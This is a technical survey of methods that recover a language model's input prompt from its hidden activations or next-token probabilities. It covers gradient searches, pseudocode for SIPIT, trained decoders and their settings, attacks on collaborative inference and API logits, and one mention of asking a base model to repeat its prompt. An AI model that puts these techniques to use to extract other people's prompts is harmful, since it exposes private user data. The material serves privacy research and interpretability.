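The default directions are the transpose of the SVD matrix, which spreads the embeddings more evenly over the coordinates. They need the lower learning rate, and the penalty helps only when the rate is too high. The SVD directions do best at the higher rate. Dong and colleagues write that the SVD directions help at any rate, but on the coding prompts at a learning rate of 0.0001 they score slightly below the default. The SVD directions also depend on the exact weights. When the search ran through a related model instead, they scored 14.8, compared with 32.1 for the default.

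No single learning rate works in every case. For short prompts on Llama-2, Dong and colleagues used 0.001 at shallow layers and 0.01 at deeper ones, while for long prompts on Llama-3 a rate of 0.001 left most of the text unreadable. The distance measure is also hard to choose in advance. Cosine distance gave the best results on long prompts with Llama-3, with an F1 of 97.9 on the mental health questions, but it takes more memory. On Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming, mean squared error recovered 64 per cent of one set of coding prompts exactly, compared with 45 per cent for cosine distance. An analyst with several activations from the same model and layer can choose both settings by testing them on her own prompts before trying to recover the unknown ones.

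The loss curve shows some failures while the search is still running. On Llama-2, progress stopped after about 20,000 steps at layer 16 but continued until 30,000 at layer 24. Layer 16 had a lower F1 (69.1 against 75.3), and Russian and Korean tokens were scattered through its English text. A lower learning rate did not help, and Dong and colleagues leave the cause open. On Llama-3.3-70B, the loss diverged for one prompt out of four, and its F1 was 72.9. Starting from random noise instead of the fixed starting point slowed convergence and worsened the results.

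Other failures happen after the optimization has succeeded, when the search picks the token whose embedding is nearest to the optimized vector. In one prompt, it returned "boyfriend" instead of "friend" because the embedding of "friend" was only the third closest. Running the model on the few nearest tokens would have shown which one was right.

### Testing candidates against the target

Qu and colleagues add this test and a constraint on the optimization. They study collaborative inference, in which people run a large model by each hosting some of its layers and passing activations to the next person. By default, their attacker is the last of four participants and receives activations after 60 layers of Llama-65B.

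Ideally the attacker would search for vectors that both reproduce the activations and lie close to the true embeddings, but he doesn't know the true embeddings. Qu and colleagues therefore use the distance to the nearest embedding of any token, which is never larger than the distance to the true one:

$$\min_{\hat{v}}\; \lVert F(\hat{v}) - A \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{T} \min_{t}\, \lVert \hat{v}_i - E(t) \rVert^2$$

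The second term is zero for any sequence of real tokens, so it can't identify the prompt. But it rules out vectors that fit the activations and lie far from every token. After each step, the search clips every vector entry to the embedding table's range in that dimension.

The second phase works through the prompt from left to right. At position j it takes the ten tokens whose embeddings are closest to the optimized vector, plus ten likely next tokens predicted by a separate language model. It appends each candidate to the tokens recovered so far, runs the model, and keeps the one whose hidden state at position j is nearest to the target state. Qu and colleagues prove that trying the whole vocabulary in this way would recover the prompt perfectly, so the optimization only shortens the list of candidates.

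They tested both parts on 150 airline reviews, switching each on and off. The figures are token accuracies in per cent.

| Optimization | Nearest token | Tested candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | 38 | 65 |
| With the constraint | 55 | 88 |

The constraint adds 16 points when the search takes the nearest token and 23 points when it tests candidates. The larger gain with testing makes sense, because testing can help only if the true token is among the candidates, and the constraint brings the vectors closer to the true tokens. The gain from testing includes whatever the second model's suggestions contribute. The differences are larger for named entities such as people and places. The full method recovered 66 per cent of these completely, compared with 4 per cent for the version without the constraint or testing.

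Token accuracy fell only slightly with depth, from 92.0 per cent through 20 layers to 90.5 through 40 and 88.4 through 60. Even without either addition, optimizing the vectors directly recovered 38 per cent of tokens through 60 layers, while Embedding Recovery had almost completely failed by layer 16 of a much smaller model. The two experiments used different prompts, models and step sizes, but the comparison suggests that gradients need not explode at depth.

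Qu and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.1 and 2,000 steps. Accuracy falls if the rate is too low for the search to converge in time or so high that it oscillates, and steps after convergence add almost nothing. Extending either candidate list past ten tokens also has a negligible effect. The constraint weight λ needs the most care. The stated default is 0.1, but the weights they compare run only from 0 to 0.01, and accuracy peaks within that range. They suspect that a heavy constraint pulls the vectors towards nearby tokens before the activations have had much influence on them.

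Qu and colleagues print two recovered texts. A review that mentions flight JP650 starts with "pp250" and several other wrong tokens but is correct from its third sentence on. The summary of a court case also starts badly, and has a few small errors later between long correct stretches. The search can recover after a wrong token, even though that token changes every later hidden state, because it picks the nearest candidate and doesn't require an exact match. The true token can still be nearest when the prefix contains mistakes. The same rule makes the search tolerant of noise. It still got 79.5 per cent of tokens right after Qu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every entry of the activations.

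An attacker may also lack some of the weights. Many people fine-tune open models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable correction to each layer. For such models, Qu and colleagues alternate between two searches. They hold the corrections fixed, starting at zero, and search for the prompt. Then they hold that prompt fixed, adjust the corrections to fit the activations better, and repeat. On a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA, the token accuracy was 85.4 per cent. Dong and colleagues instead train the open base model to imitate the target model's hidden states, then run Token Basis Selection on the imitation. Their best F1 was 43, though on different models.

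### One token at a time

SIPIT, the algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, finds the prompt's tokens one at a time, from first to last, instead of optimizing the whole prompt. In the pseudocode below, F(e) is the hidden state at position t when the input is the recovered tokens followed by the vector e, V is the vocabulary size, and ε is the tolerance.

```
recovered = empty list
for each position t from 1 to T:
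    tried = empty set
    e = starting vector
    repeat at most V times:
        move e one gradient step to reduce ||F(e) - h_t||²
        v = the untried token whose embedding is nearest to e
        if ||F(embedding of v) - h_t|| <= ε:
            add v to recovered and go to the next position
        add v to tried
```

The vector e only determines the order in which the search tries tokens. The search accepts a token only if it reproduces the target state, so a bad gradient slows the search but does not make the recovered text less accurate. Because the search never tries a token twice at the same position, the bound of T × V tests holds for any order, including a random one.

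Two additions improve the order in which the search tests tokens. It caps the length of each gradient at 1, which keeps steep regions from moving e too far, and after every 50 tokens it moves e to the embedding of the nearest untried token. On versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, the search tested about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary, or some 60 tokens per position for Mistral and 270 for Llama. At that rate, a ten-token prompt on Llama takes about 2,700 tests, compared with a maximum of 1.28 million.

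In the main test, Nikolaou and colleagues gave SIPIT the hidden states of GPT-2 small at one layer for 100 prompts of 20 tokens, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 random sequences. SIPIT recovered every token of every prompt. Trying the tokens in random order did too, but took far longer. HardPrompts, a gradient method by Wen and colleagues, recovered none of them. It was a weak comparison because it was designed for models that match text with images, and it looks for prompts that work well, which need not be the original ones.

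The theory predicts perfect recovery from exact states, so the experiment mainly shows that ordinary floating-point arithmetic doesn't prevent it and that the gradient guides the search well. SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts on each of the two rounded models. Nikolaou and colleagues present this as a test of robustness to noise, but if the search used the same rounded weights that produced the targets, rounding would affect candidates and targets identically and the test would contain no noise.

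The choice of layer matters less here than for the methods that optimize all positions together. Each test runs more layers when the target is deeper, but for prompts of 20 to 200 tokens the total time rose only slightly with depth. Nikolaou and colleagues suspect that deeper states give clearer directions, so the search needs fewer tests.

The tolerance is the only setting that can produce wrong text. It must be below the noise margin, which an analyst rarely knows. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest either starting with a small tolerance and raising it only when no token passes, or setting it from states whose text is known. Raising it is risky because every token may also fail when an earlier token is wrong or when the weights, layer or precision don't match the target. Their published pseudocode doesn't handle this case and moves on with one token missing, which puts every later token in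 the wrong position. An implementation should instead stop and report the position where no token passes.

### Committing each token once

Słowikowski and Majewski also go from left to right, but they finish the optimization before considering any tokens. At each position, Adam adjusts a vector until the mean squared error between its hidden state and the target falls below 10⁻⁴ or the step budget runs out. The search then runs the model on the C tokens nearest to the vector, in order of distance, and accepts the first one that reproduces the target within tolerance. If none does, it accepts the nearest token and continues.

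They tested three settings on GPT-2 small, with its last layer as the target and ten-token prompts from a large web corpus.

| Step budget | Candidates C | Prompts | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5 |

Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the rise from 66.9 to 97.5 per cent to the wider candidate window. But the step budget also doubled, and in their own sweep with 2,000 candidates, exact match rose from about 14 per cent at 250 steps to 84 per cent at 2,000. These figures suggest that the extra steps account for more than half of the improvement and the wider window for the rest, although the samples of prompts differ in size. At 10,000 tokens, the window covers a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the most accurate setting is partly an exhaustive search.

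On the same 100 prompts, the second setting recovered 73 per cent exactly, the third 96 per cent and SIPIT 100 per cent. The gap arises because Słowikowski and Majewski eventually accept a token that has failed the test, while SIPIT keeps trying other tokens, through the whole vocabulary if necessary. Committing late does let Słowikowski and Majewski observe the optimization itself. The true token was typically among the nearest neighbours within 300 steps when the search succeeded, and typically never came that close when it failed, however long the search ran.

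They chose their other settings through similar comparisons. A learning rate of 0.05 worked best among those they tried between 0.01 and 0.5, since higher rates reduced the loss faster at first but then overshot. They lower the rate gradually and cap the gradient norm at 1, because without these steps the loss spiked early and some searches never recovered. Ranking candidates by the sum of absolute differences placed the true token nearer the top than ranking by cosine similarity or the dot product. Starting from zeros or a random token's embedding worked better than starting from random noise.

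The second setting produced 542 wrong tokens in 450 prompts, most often "the", the comma, "and" and "of". The embeddings of such words lie close together, so the optimized vector must come extremely close to the right one to be nearer to it than to a neighbour. Słowikowski and Majewski also report that 417 of the wrong tokens begin with a space, but this may not be informative, because most words in running English do in GPT-2's vocabulary. Common tokens also accumulate more errors because they appear more often, so an error rate per token would better test whether crowded embeddings explain the errors.

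Many of the 542 errors probably result from earlier ones, since a wrong token alters every later state. About 149 ten-token prompts failed, with an average of 3.6 wrong tokens each. In these prompts, the recovered text is unreliable after the first wrong token, so correcting that token and searching again from there is likely to fix several others.

### Settings to start from

The table lists the settings that the four teams used or recommend. Step counts are for the whole prompt in the first two rows and for a single token in the other two.

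| Search | Distance to the target | Optimizer and learning rate | Steps | Tokens tested per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding Recovery, Token Basis Selection | Mean squared error or cosine | AdamW, 0.0001 to 0.01 | 50,000 | None |
| Qu and colleagues | Squared Euclidean | Gradient descent, 0.1 | 2,000 | 20 |
| SIPIT | Euclidean | Gradient descent, gradient length at most 1 | One per token tested | Until one matches |
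| Słowikowski and Majewski | Mean squared error | Adam, 0.05, gradient length at most 1 | 600 to 2,000 | Up to 100 to 10,000 |

SIPIT is the safest choice when the targets and weights are exact, because it can't accept a token that fails the test. If the states are noisy or the weights are only approximately right, every token may fail, and choosing the nearest of several candidates, as Qu and colleagues do, tolerates these errors better. A search can combine the two rules by choosing the nearest candidate only when nothing matches, as long as it marks that position as doubtful.

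### What a missing state costs

SIPIT needs the hidden state at every position because it uses each state to identify one token, given the tokens before it. If one state is missing from the middle of the sequence, the search has to identify two tokens together from the next state. For Llama-3, that means up to 16 billion tests of token pairs instead of 256,000 tests of single tokens. Each further missing state in a row multiplies the number by 128,000. The extreme case is having only the state at the end of the prompt.

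Activation calibration and the single-commitment search rely on the same comparisons, so they lose them too. When only the last state is available, the prompt length is also unknown, so the search has to run separately for each plausible length.

### Searching from a single vector

A search that has only one vector must judge whole prompts, and it uses the gradient to decide which token to replace. Suppose the current guess has token u at position i, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the distance with respect to the input vector there. Replacing u with v changes the distance by approximately

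$$\big(E(v) - E(u)\big)\cdot g_i$$

One backward pass gives $g_i$ for all positions, and a matrix multiplication then gives this estimate for every possible replacement. For a ten-token prompt on Llama-3, that is 1.28 million replacements. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large change, so the search runs the model on the most promising replacements and keeps the best.

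The toy model from the first section shows why the extra runs are worth it. Its second hidden state is the second token's vector plus half of the first token's vector, and the target is (0.5, 1), which belongs to the prompt a, b. These are the squared distances of all nine prompts from the target:

| First token | Second token a | Second token b | Second token c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 1 |
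| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Suppose the search starts at c, c. According to the gradient, the best replacement is changing the second token to b, which lowers the squared distance from 1.25 to 0.25. From c, b, the replacement with the largest estimated gain, 1, is changing the second token to a, but this raises the squared distance back to 1.25. The second-ranked replacement, changing the first token to a, has an estimated gain of only 0.5 but gives the right answer. A search that tests the top two replacements instead of relying on the estimate therefore finds the answer at this step.

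The same search stalls when it starts at b, a. None of the four possible replacements brings the prompt closer to the target, although two leave the distance unchanged. Distance is also a poor measure of progress, since b, a has no correct token and still lies closer to the target than a, a or a, c, which have one each. If the search had the full sequence of states, the first state would have ruled out b as the first token.

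Practical methods therefore need some way to leave such points. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars et al., 2025) introduces SODA (Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam), which searches for the input that produced a known output, so its target is the vector of the model's scores for every possible next token. SODA returns to continuous weights, one for each vocabulary token at each position, and updates them with Adam. The weights also decay during the search, which reduces the influence of tokens that looked good early, and the search restarts periodically. Skapars and colleagues find that SODA can recover short inputs exactly but struggles with inputs of 15 tokens or more.

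## Training a decoder and using it

A decoder learns to turn activations back into text by training on texts paired with their activations. Training the decoder once replaces the separate search for each target.

### Texts, activations and a projection

The builder first collects texts like those she expects to recover. She runs the target model on each one up to the chosen layer and stores the text with its activation, either the full state sequence or only the last state. If a system prompt or chat template comes before the target prompts, it should also come before the training texts, because it changes every later state. One state of Llama-3.1-8B takes 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, so the last states of 640,000 texts take about 5 gigabytes. If each text has 16 tokens, the full state sequences take about 84 gigabytes.

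The decoder usually combines a text generator, normally an existing language model, with a small network called a projection. The projection turns the activation into vectors that the generator accepts in place of token embeddings. This helps because the generator and the model that produced the activation may use vectors of different lengths, and even if the lengths match, the same entry means different things in the two models. When Dong and colleagues inverted middle-layer states of GPT-2, adding a projection improved the F1 score by about 33 per cent.

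Training adjusts the projection, and sometimes the generator as well, so that the decoder gives the true text a high probability. For a text with tokens $s_1, \ldots, s_T$ and activation $h$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\big(s_t \mid h,\, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}\big)$$

Each term is close to zero if the decoder gave the correct token a probability near 1, and grows as that probability falls. While predicting token t, the decoder is given the true earlier tokens, even if it would have got some of them wrong, a practice called teacher forcing. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) also uses label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct token to about 0.925 and spreads the other 0.075 evenly over the vocabulary, to keep the decoder from becoming overconfident.

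### Evidence and prior

The average loss over the training texts is lowest when the decoder's probabilities equal p(x | h), the probability of each text x given the activation h. By Bayes' theorem, as in the first section, p(x | h) combines the evidence from the activation, p(h | x), with the prior from the training texts, p(x).

The toy model from the first section shows how the prior and the evidence combine. Its target belongs to the prompt a, b, and the nearest wrong prompt is c, b. Suppose that the projection blurs the states of these two prompts, so that the evidence favours a, b by only 2 to 1, and that c, b is four times as common as a, b in the training texts. The prior then outweighs the evidence, and the decoder gives c, b a probability of two thirds, even though a, b fits the activation perfectly.

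Dong and colleagues conclude from Bayes' theorem that an attacker should train on texts as similar as possible to the victim's prompts. This advice is sound, but only because real decoders read activations imprecisely. Almost surely, only one text produces any exact state h, so p(h | x) is zero for every other text x, and a perfect decoder would find the right text whatever the prior. The less precisely a decoder reads activations, the more its answer depends on the training texts.

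### Greedy decoding, beam search and sampling

A trained decoder assigns a probability to every possible text, so its user still has to choose one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. It is fast and always gives the same answer for a given activation. In the toy case that answer is c, b, which is wrong.

The most probable first token does not always begin the most probable text. If the decoder gives "c" a probability of 0.6 as the first token but splits this evenly between two continuations, each of those texts has a probability of 0.3. A text that starts with "a" is more probable if "a" has a probability of 0.4 and only one possible continuation. Beam search can find this text because it keeps several partial texts, extends each by one token at a time, and retains the most probable results. It helps when the decoder's probabilities are right and greedy decoding picks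 a wrong token early, but the texts it returns often differ by only a word or two.

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. In the toy case, each sample has a one in three chance of being a, b, so ten samples have a 98 per cent chance of including it at least once. The user then chooses among the samples with the re-encoding check, running the language model on each one and finding that a, b reproduces the target exactly. The same approach works on large models. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* reports that, for a decoder that inverts activations of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, the best of 64 samples had a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the target, against 0.80 for a single sample. These similarities were computed after subtracting an average activation from both vectors.

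The training loss compares tokens, not activations, so a wrong word that barely changes the activation can be penalized as much as one that changes it a great deal. Choosing among candidate texts by re-encoding them also compensates for this. Anyone who cannot run the model has to rely on the decoder's own probabilities instead.

### Translating a full state sequence

Dong and colleagues treat hidden states as a foreign language and inversion as translation. They use T5-base, an encoder-decoder model from Google. Its encoder reads the whole input in both directions, and its decoder attends to all of the encoder's output as it writes. A projection converts each of the target model's hidden states into a vector of 768 numbers, the size T5-base uses, and the encoder receives one vector for each token of the unknown prompt.

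For short prompts, they trained this inverter for one pass over about two million instructions. For long prompts, they used NoRobots, a set of 9,485 instructions on general topics with up to 3,384 tokens each. With so few texts, the decoder didn't produce usable prompts until the third pass. Extending training to ten passes improved results on questions about mental health but not on coding problems, which are rarer in general instructions.

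For this kind of target, someone with the exact states and the weights does better with a left-to-right search that tests each token. The decoder is faster on each new prompt and tolerates a missing or slightly different model.

### A whole text from the last token

A search can't test tokens one at a time when it has only a single state, but a decoder can be trained to read any vector. Zhao and colleagues train one that recovers the whole text from the last state alone. Their design follows LLaVA, which feeds images to a language model by converting them into vectors that stand in for token embeddings.

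The projection, which they call an adapter, turns one state h into k vectors. A two-layer network first shrinks h to half its length, then expands it into k pieces $\tilde{x}_1, \ldots, \tilde{x}_k$, each as long as the generator's embeddings. The adapter then combines each piece with the original state:

$$x_i = \mathrm{LN}\big(W_s h + g_i\, \tilde{x}_i\big), \qquad i = 1, \ldots, k$$

LN rescales the result to a standard size. The matrix $W_s$ leaves the state unchanged if the two models' vectors have the same length and otherwise converts it. The learned number $g_i$ controls how much the network contributes to position i. The generator receives the k vectors, followed by a system prompt and an instruction, then writes the text.

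The main experiments train only the adapter, not the generator. With k = 16 and 4,096-number vectors on both sides, the adapter has about 143 million weights, compared with eight billion in the generator. Zhao and colleagues also tried updating the generator, using LoRA corrections and 960,000 more texts, but this raised ROUGE-1 by only 0.03 and ROUGE-2 by 0.05. These are F1 scores from 0 to 1, for single words and for pairs of neighbouring words respectively.

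The training texts were 640,000 Wikipedia passages, all of one length. The table gives results on 1,000 new passages for adapters trained at each length. The target and the generator are the same model, and the activations come from layer 10. GPT-4.1-mini judged how well the recovered text preserved names and other entities, and whether it kept to the topic. Five people also scored 200 passages, and their scores were slightly lower than GPT-4.1-mini's on both measures.

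| Tokens | Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Entities | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 16 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 32 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 64 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 16 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 128 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 256 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

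The exact wording is lost much faster than the topic. ROUGE-1 levels off at 0.30, but this probably overstates how much of the wording survives in long texts. Long English texts share many common words whatever their subject, so chance alone produces more overlap at 256 tokens than at 16. Zhao and colleagues report a BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, of 0.63 at 256 tokens, compared with 0.40 for a decoder trained on mismatched texts and states. But the mismatched decoder worked on 16-token texts, and a control at 256 tokens would probably have scored higher.

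The mismatched decoder shows how much the 16-token results depend on the activation. It was trained on texts paired with activations from unrelated texts, so it could only learn what Wikipedia passages look like in general. Its loss was 3.08 per token, compared with 1.33 for the decoder trained on matched pairs. The prior alone therefore leaves about 71 bits of uncertainty about a 16-token passage, and the activation removes about 40 of them, though these figures are rough because label smoothing may have raised both losses. In another control, the decoder had to write the words in reverse order. ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, fell only from 0.47 to 0.41, while the mismatched decoder scored 0.08. The drop should have been larger if the decoder had mostly been completing familiar sentences.

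The decline with length more likely reflects how much an adapter of this size can extract after training on this many passages than a lack of information in the state. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to an information bottleneck, since one vector has to summarize more and more text. But a state of Llama-3.2-3B can hold about eleven times as many bits as a 256-token text needs, and by the injectivity proof, the exact last state almost surely identifies the text at any of these lengths. Details of early words may survive only as tiny differences between states that are hard for a smooth network to separate. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 640,000 passages raised BERTScore from 0.64 to 0.80, although the last doubling added less than 0.02.

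The published scores also depend on knowing the length of the text. The adapter worked best when k equalled the number of tokens. It did worse with fewer vectors, and also with 32 vectors for a 16-token text. A user cannot tell the length of a text from a single state, so they would have to train adapters for several lengths, decode with each, and compare the results by re-encoding them.

### Sampling many texts near one activation

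InversionView, the method of Huang and colleagues, samples a decoder to find many texts whose activations lie close to one target. The largest model they examined was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. They tested it on questions that require recalling facts and studied only a small set of important attention heads in the upper layers. The usual alternative, activation patching, replaces an activation with one from another input and records how the output changes. Patching can show where in the network the information lies, but researchers must first guess what to vary. Sampling can suggest what to vary, but a person still has to read the samples, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes laborious for many activations.

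Larger models also take more compute because many samples miss the target, and the researcher has to generate and re-encode every sample before knowing which to keep. If, hypothetically, one sample in fifty falls within the threshold, collecting 100 usable texts takes about 5,000 samples, compared with about 200 if one in two does. The more closely the generator follows the activation, the fewer samples the researcher needs.

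InverseScope, by Luo and colleagues, is designed to produce the same number of nearby texts from fewer samples. Earlier generators usually take the activation as an extra token in front of the text. Luo and colleagues feed it in through dedicated control layers instead, and report that this substantially improves sample efficiency. One plausible reason is that a generator can attend less to a token at the start as the text grows, while a control layer can act on every token the generator writes. They also report that their generator works on inputs unlike its training texts.

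Researchers have used a trained decoder to find analogies between whole sentences in the geometry of activations. Earlier work found a similar pattern in word vectors, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is near "queen". To read the result of such a sum, a researcher needs a decoder that accepts vectors no text has produced, and enough decoded samples to tell whether the result has a stable meaning.

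### Decoding from next-token probabilities

Someone who can only use a model through an online interface can't see its hidden states but may be able to get next-token probabilities. Morris and colleagues built a decoder for this case, logit2text, in 2023. It takes the list of probabilities after the prompt, one for each token in the vocabulary, and cuts it into pieces as long as the decoder's vectors. For Llama 2, which has 32,000 tokens, and a decoder with 768-number vectors, this makes 42 pieces. Each piece contains the probabilities of tokens that happen to have neighbouring numbers in the vocabulary.

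Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found a much shorter form for the same information. The model computes the score of token i as the dot product of its last hidden state h with a vector $w_i$, then softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax subtracts the same constant from the logarithm of every score's exponential, so the constant disappears when one compares two tokens:

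$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h$$

Holding token j fixed and letting i run over as many other tokens as h has entries gives one linear equation per entry. Together, these equations contain the same information as h unless some are redundant. To avoid that, Nazir and colleagues use 100 more tokens than the minimum, chosen at random. Their method, PILS, doesn't need the vectors $w_i$, because the decoder's projection can learn to undo any fixed linear transformation of the state. PILS therefore reduces decoding from probabilities to decoding from hidden states.

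The shorter form is also cheaper to obtain. Some interfaces report only the probability of the most likely token but let users raise the scores of chosen tokens. A user can work out a token's original probability by finding the smallest increase that makes it the most likely. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, logit2text would need this for all 100,277 tokens, while PILS needs it for about 4,600, so a PILS user can record 21 steps of the model's reply for the same price as one step with logit2text.

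Nazir and colleagues use the last-layer states from the extra steps as further input. Each new token of the reply comes with another state that depends on the entire prompt, and parts of the prompt that leave little trace at first may influence the reply later. The table gives the percentage of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that T5-base inverters recovered exactly. All of them were trained on the same two million instructions. The first column of results is for new prompts from that collection, and the others are for coding requests and for conversations that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless models.

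| Steps in training | Steps in use | Instructions | Coding | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 32 | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| 32 | 64 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |
| Best earlier method | | 23.4 | 16.9 | 6.6 |

With one step, PILS uses the same information as logit2text, which recovered 17.0 per cent of the instructions. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the additional steps. A decoder trained on only 16 steps also did better when given more at test time, especially on coding requests. Recording the steps takes more storage, over 500 gigabytes for two million replies of 16 tokens.

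A decoder isn't always necessary. The base version of Llama 2, which has not been trained to chat, tends to repeat its context word for word. Asking it for its prompt, in the most successful of several wordings, recovered 64.5 per cent of the conversations exactly, compared with 35.4 per cent for PILS. The same approach recovered none from the chat version.

### The choices a builder makes

The designs differ mainly in what goes into the decoder and in which parts learn:

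| Decoder | Input | Generator | Parts that learn | Training texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Every state at one layer | T5-base | Projection and generator | Two million instructions, or 9,485 longer ones |
| Zhao and colleagues | The last state at one layer | Llama or Qwen, 3 to 72 billion parameters | Adapter | 640,000 Wikipedia passages |
| Nazir and colleagues | 1 to 64 compressed distributions | T5-base | Projection and generator | Two million instructions |

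The training texts should match the prompts the builder expects in subject, format and especially length, because they set the prior. With the 9,485 instructions, Dong and colleagues tried limits of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens per training text, and 256 gave the best results on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama-3.3-70B, raising the limit from 256 to 512 tokens increased F1 on mental health questions from 56 to 91, and 1,024 tokens gave 89. A low limit probably leaves the decoder without examples of long prompts, while a high one requires a small model to learn long texts from few examples. The builder has to test several limits to find the right one.

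Whether a decoder works from one state or a sequence usually depends on what the activations' owner has released. If both are available, the sequence is much better, because each state holds a lot of information about its own token and the decoder can translate piece by piece. Dong and colleagues' inverter recovers most tokens of prompts about a thousand tokens long, while a decoder of similar design working from a single state loses half the words at only 16 tokens.

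Only those who record the activations themselves can choose the layer, and the evidence on which layer is best conflicts. For Llama-3.1-8B, Zhao and colleagues recovered the most words from layers 10 and 15 of 32, with a ROUGE-1 of 0.48, which fell to 0.40 by layer 30. For Gemma-7B, the score rose from 0.45 at layer 4 to a high of 0.64 at layer 26 of 28. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that recovery from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B generally improves with depth and that early layers are much harder. It scores the gist and specific details of a text rather than its words, on six kinds of text, which may explain part of the difference. It also finds that no single layer is best for every kind. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) trains separate inverters on layers 7 and 15 of Llama 3. One test gives similar results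 for both layers, and another gives higher results for layer 15.

A decoder normally works only for the model and layer it was trained on, because the same vector means different things elsewhere. Closely related models can be an exception. The T5 inverter that Dong and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1 did nearly as well on Llama-3, which Llama-3.1 derives from. Nazir and colleagues propose a way to move their inverter to a different model family without retraining.

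The same generator can be used for different targets. Llama-3.2-3B recovered its own states about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. Both scored 0.52 on ROUGE-1 for states of Mistral-7B, while Qwen generators with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 0.48, 0.47 and 0.51. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the generator's family matters more than its size. However, the differences are small and the Qwen models needed different training settings, so the safer conclusion is that a larger generator is not worthwhile.

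### How decoders go wrong

Decoders can write coherent text that is wrong, so coherence is no evidence that a recovered text is correct. One Wikipedia passage in Zhao and colleagues' tests introduces a list of people called Rob James. The decoder wrote a passage of the same form about Mark Jones, using the wrong name consistently. Teacher forcing helps explain this. In training, the decoder always continued from correct tokens, but in use it continues from its own, so after writing one wrong name it is likely to repeat that name.

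Decoders recover names, numbers and dates least accurately, because the prior contains many equally plausible alternatives. From a passage about the 37th Academy Awards and 18 films, the decoder of Zhao and colleagues produced the 80th awards and 14 films. A second decoder, which they adapted from the vec2text system for text embeddings, produced the 59th awards and eight films. The two outputs had the same subject and sentence structure but differed in exactly the details that both got wrong. Comparing several samples from one decoder may also reveal which details are guesses. On medical notes, which were absent from its training data, Zhao and colleagues' decoder kept the general clinical picture but sometimes invented details, such as an impossible body mass index.

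A search's mistakes are easier to spot than a trained decoder's, because stray foreign tokens in an optimized prompt show where the search failed. Dong and colleagues found no such tokens in the T5 inverter's texts, but some texts were missing entire sentences, mostly from the middle or end of the prompt. An analyst with the full state sequence can detect these omissions by comparing the number of recovered tokens with the number of states.

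### Decoders that describe

Some models take an activation and produce text about it without trying to recover the input. LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about activations, and *Activation Oracles* extends the approach to arbitrary questions. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of one model trained to describe an activation and another trained to rebuild the activation from the description.

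Suppose a state comes from the message "My flight was cancelled and nobody will refund me." An inverter might return "My flight was delayed and nobody will pay me back", while a describing model might return "a customer complaining about an airline". Both answers are useful, but the re-encoding check applies only to the first. Running the language model on the second produces the state of the description itself, which can be far from the target even if the description is accurate.

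*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* argues that this makes descriptions harder to trust. Researchers dispute whether a description reflects the activation or the describing model's own knowledge. Most describing models also learn from labels written by people or other models, and these labels are guesses about what activations contain. An NLA avoids labels, but its descriptions are judged only by how well another model can rebuild the activation from them, so training may find descriptions that allow a good reconstruction without being accurate.

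A description of an activation can include something the model has inferred but its input never states, such as that a customer is lying, whereas an inverter returns only the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* uses inversion to test for this advantage. An inverter recovers text from the activation, and a language model answers questions from that text. If its answers are as good as those of a model that reads the activation directly, the questions required nothing beyond the input.

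The gap between the two kinds of output can be modest. On 400 held-out passages, *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* ran the texts from an NLA through the original model. The resulting activations had a cosine similarity to the target of between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on the setup. One sample from the paper's own decoder reached 0.80, and the closest passage in a sample of ten million tokens of web text reached 0.60. The NLA's texts were far less fluent than the decoder's sample or the web passage.

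## Accuracy on ordinary prompts

Published comparisons of search and decoder on clean, natural text give conflicting results. Dong and colleagues' decoder recovers short prompts better than their searches do, but their searches do better on long prompts. Qu and colleagues' search gets nearly four times as many tokens right as the best decoder they tried. The teams used different models, layers, prompts and measures, and they gave their decoders different parts of the activation. These differences account for much of the disagreement.

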